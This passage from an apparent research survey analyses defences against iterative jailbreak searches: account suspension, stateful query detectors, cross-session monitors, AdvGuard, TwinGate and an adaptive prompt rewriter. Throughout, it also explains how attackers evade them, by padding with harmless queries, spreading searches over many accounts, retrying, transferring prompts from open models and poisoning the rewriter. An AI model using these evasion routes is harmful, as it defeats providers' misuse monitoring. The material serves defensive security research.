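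Suspending accounts penalises attackers for failed attempts. If a provider flagged every query in a search and closed an account after 20 flags, an 877-query search would need 44 accounts. Both conditions are assumptions, not any provider's known policy, and the number of accounts depends heavily on the share of queries flagged.

| Share of queries flagged | Accounts for 25 queries | Accounts for 877 queries | Accounts for 25,000 queries |
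|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 44 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 125 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Suspension seriously hinders a long search if the classifiers recognise most of its queries, but it does little against attacks that need only 25 calls.

A fixed limit of 20 flags would also penalise heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, a developer who sent 100,000 harmless requests would collect about 50 flags. The provider could instead close accounts when flagged queries exceed a set share of the total, but an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless queries. With a 5% limit, an attacker whose own queries were all flagged would need to add 19 harmless ones for each, making about 17,500 calls in total instead of 877. The rule would still make the search longer and more expensive.

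The automated attack by Davies and colleagues succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, but it took 660,000 queries against one system and 800,000 against the other, and drew many flags. It ran on accounts exempt from bans, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts closed. If only one query in ten drew a flag, 660,000 queries would use up 3,300 accounts under the 20-flag rule. The queries cost only $330 and $210, so their price gave little protection.

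The paper advises providers to monitor across many queries, combine several sources of data, analyse traffic as it arrives and afterwards, and design the system to stay safe when an individual check fails.

### Stateful detection in image classifiers

A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones. Researchers first developed the idea for image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a detector that stores past queries and calculates the average distance from each new query $q$ to the $k$ most similar ones, $q_1,\dots,q_k$:

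$$d(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e(q)-e(q_i)\rVert.$$

Here $e$ is an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. The detector flags the query if $d(q)$ falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger a flag if they arrived in random order. The false-alarm rate could be higher in real use, because one person may submit several photographs of the same scene.

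*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this detector for catching only a small proportion of an attack's queries, partly because it resets after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore continue. Blacklight compares compact fingerprints (hashes) of the images, which takes less computation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

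That result did not hold up against attackers who adapted. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that an attacker can adjust the size and direction of each change to keep the queries just different enough to avoid detection, and that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, which causes false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) responds by using the classifier's answers as well as the queries, because an attack's successive results are correlated over time.

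Token search should be easier to detect by query similarity than an attack on images, because its queries repeat the same harmful request. An attacker could reword the request each time, but this would add noise to the search because the wording also affects the score. QROA's universal version spreads its queries over 20 requests, but each request and each suffix still recurs many times.

A detector that relied only on similarity between queries could flag legitimate users. A shop that uses a language model to sort customer reviews, for example, may send the same instructions thousands of times with only the review changed. In a token search, the queries are similar and the model also keeps refusing them, so a detector that used both signals should cause fewer false alarms.

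### Monitors for language models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that follow each user across conversations. A simple version reads up to about 100 of the user's latest queries, but an attacker can push harmful queries out of that window by sending many harmless ones afterwards. To prevent this, another version scores every query for harm, keeps the 30 highest-scoring, and asks a language model whether together they suggest misuse.

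Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Keeping only the most suspicious queries raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. Adding harmless queries could still raise the false-alarm rate considerably. One likely reason is that the 30 most suspicious of several hundred harmless queries can also look harmful.

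These tests mainly used decomposition attacks, which are harder to detect than jailbreaks. A trained classifier that examined prompts one at a time reached an AUC of 0.76 on decomposed requests and 0.89 on jailbreak prompts. The monitor might therefore do better against a token search, in which every query contains the harmful request.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for the pattern that an iterative search leaves. It is meant to detect attempts to steal system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model. AdvGuard first checks each query by itself, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough. When the queries in a linked group are unusually similar, a neural network classifies the pattern of links as either an attack or ordinary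 rewording.

AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attacks in mixed traffic, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%. When Nayan and colleagues ran AdvGuard during two attacks that adapt to the target's responses, at most 1% of attempts recovered the exact system prompt. This is encouraging because those attacks, like QROA, improve their queries over many rounds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, however, a service that received a million harmless queries a day would block 34,000 of them. AdvGuard also assumes that all the attacker's queries belong to one session, so it does not cover attacks spread over several accounts.

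### Attackers with many accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to link queries without using any information about who sent them. It compares each request with all earlier traffic. One encoder is trained to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their topics look unrelated. A second, untrained encoder recognises near-copies of earlier requests, and the system gives each copy the same verdict as the original.

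TwinGate stopped at least one request in more than 76% of decomposition attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Its treatment of near-copies reduces false alarms but could be a weakness against token search. If TwinGate allowed the first query in a search, it would probably allow later ones that differed by only a few tokens, leaving only the model's own refusals as protection. The published tests do not cover this case.

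Sun, Zhao and colleagues are much less optimistic in a later study with the same first author. They assume that the attacker can open new accounts that the provider cannot connect, and that ordinary users ask for the same pieces of information as the attacker. If those users also have new accounts, the provider cannot tell an attack request from a harmless one. In one test with 91 tasks and 365 pieces of information, each piece had one attack request and one matching harmless request. Blocking one piece per task stopped every attack, but it also blocked 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25%.

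Retries make the defender's position worse. If the service allows a request for piece $i$ with probability $r_i$, and the attacker can make $R$ independent attempts at each piece, the chance of obtaining every piece is

$$\prod_i \big[1-(1-r_i)^R\big].$$

If an attacker needs four pieces and each request has a 50% chance of succeeding, the attacker gets all four 6% of the time with one attempt per piece and 88% of the time with up to five.

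The researchers then tested ten defence policies, including a version of TwinGate. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

This result applies only partly to token search, because QROA repeats an openly harmful request, which can let the provider link accounts that have nothing else visible in common. A limit on flags per account still gives little protection if new accounts are free and the provider cannot link them.

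Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that effective defence needs additional measures, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for each new account or control over how people use the answers. Even a small cost per account could make a search much more expensive. At $5 each, the 44 accounts in the earlier example would cost $220, compared with about 11 cents for the calls at GPT-3.5's 2024 price.

### A defence that changes during the search

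Another approach makes the results of an attacker's earlier queries misleading instead of trying to identify the attacker. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small model in front of the target to rewrite each prompt. They first train this rewriter so that the target answers harmless prompts well and refuses harmful ones. The rewriter then keeps learning while in use. When the target refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that similar prompts are more likely to fail.

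Such a defence breaks QROA's assumption that the target does not react to earlier prompts. A suffix's score may fall as the defence learns from the attacker's failures, which would make the stored results out of date. The updates also apply to everyone who uses the rewriter, so the defence can learn from an attack spread over many accounts without linking them.

Similar prompts arriving in quick succession could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To limit this, the method weakens updates that point the same way as recent ones and mixes in examples from the original training data.

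AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. Against this attack, a harm measure based on the safety classifier Llama Guard fell from 0.67 without a defence to 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with one that kept learning. Kaneko and colleagues also report better answers to harmless prompts. However, the defence treats every refusal as evidence of harm, so if the target wrongly refused a harmless question, the defence could learn to repeat the mistake. Someone could send such questions on purpose to make the service worse for others.

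### Costs to other users and searches out of reach

To link queries, the provider must keep records of what people ask. AdvGuard keeps a limited history for each session, the monitor from Brown and colleagues follows each user across sessions, and TwinGate stores a numerical representation of every request from every user. Records that cover more time and more users catch slower and more scattered searches, but they are also more intrusive. Identity checks raise a similar problem because they exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

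False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts are running a search, and a monitor catches all of them while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the others. It would flag about 2,000 innocent accounts along with the 100 attackers. Automatically closing every flagged account would be hard to justify, so slowing the accounts down or having a person review them is a more reasonable first response.

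Legitimate security testers send the same queries as attackers, so a provider can register them and exempt their accounts from bans, as happened for Davies and colleagues. Independent researchers without an exemption could lose access for finding flaws that the provider would want to know about. An attacker who gained control of an exempt account could also use it to avoid bans.

None of these measures affects a search that runs on an open model. An attacker who then sends 25 finished prompts to the target would need at most two accounts under the 20-flag rule. Transferred prompts are less reliable, but rate limits do almost nothing to stop them. Monitoring across accounts could still help if many people used the same universal suffix, because the provider could look for the repeated string and block it.
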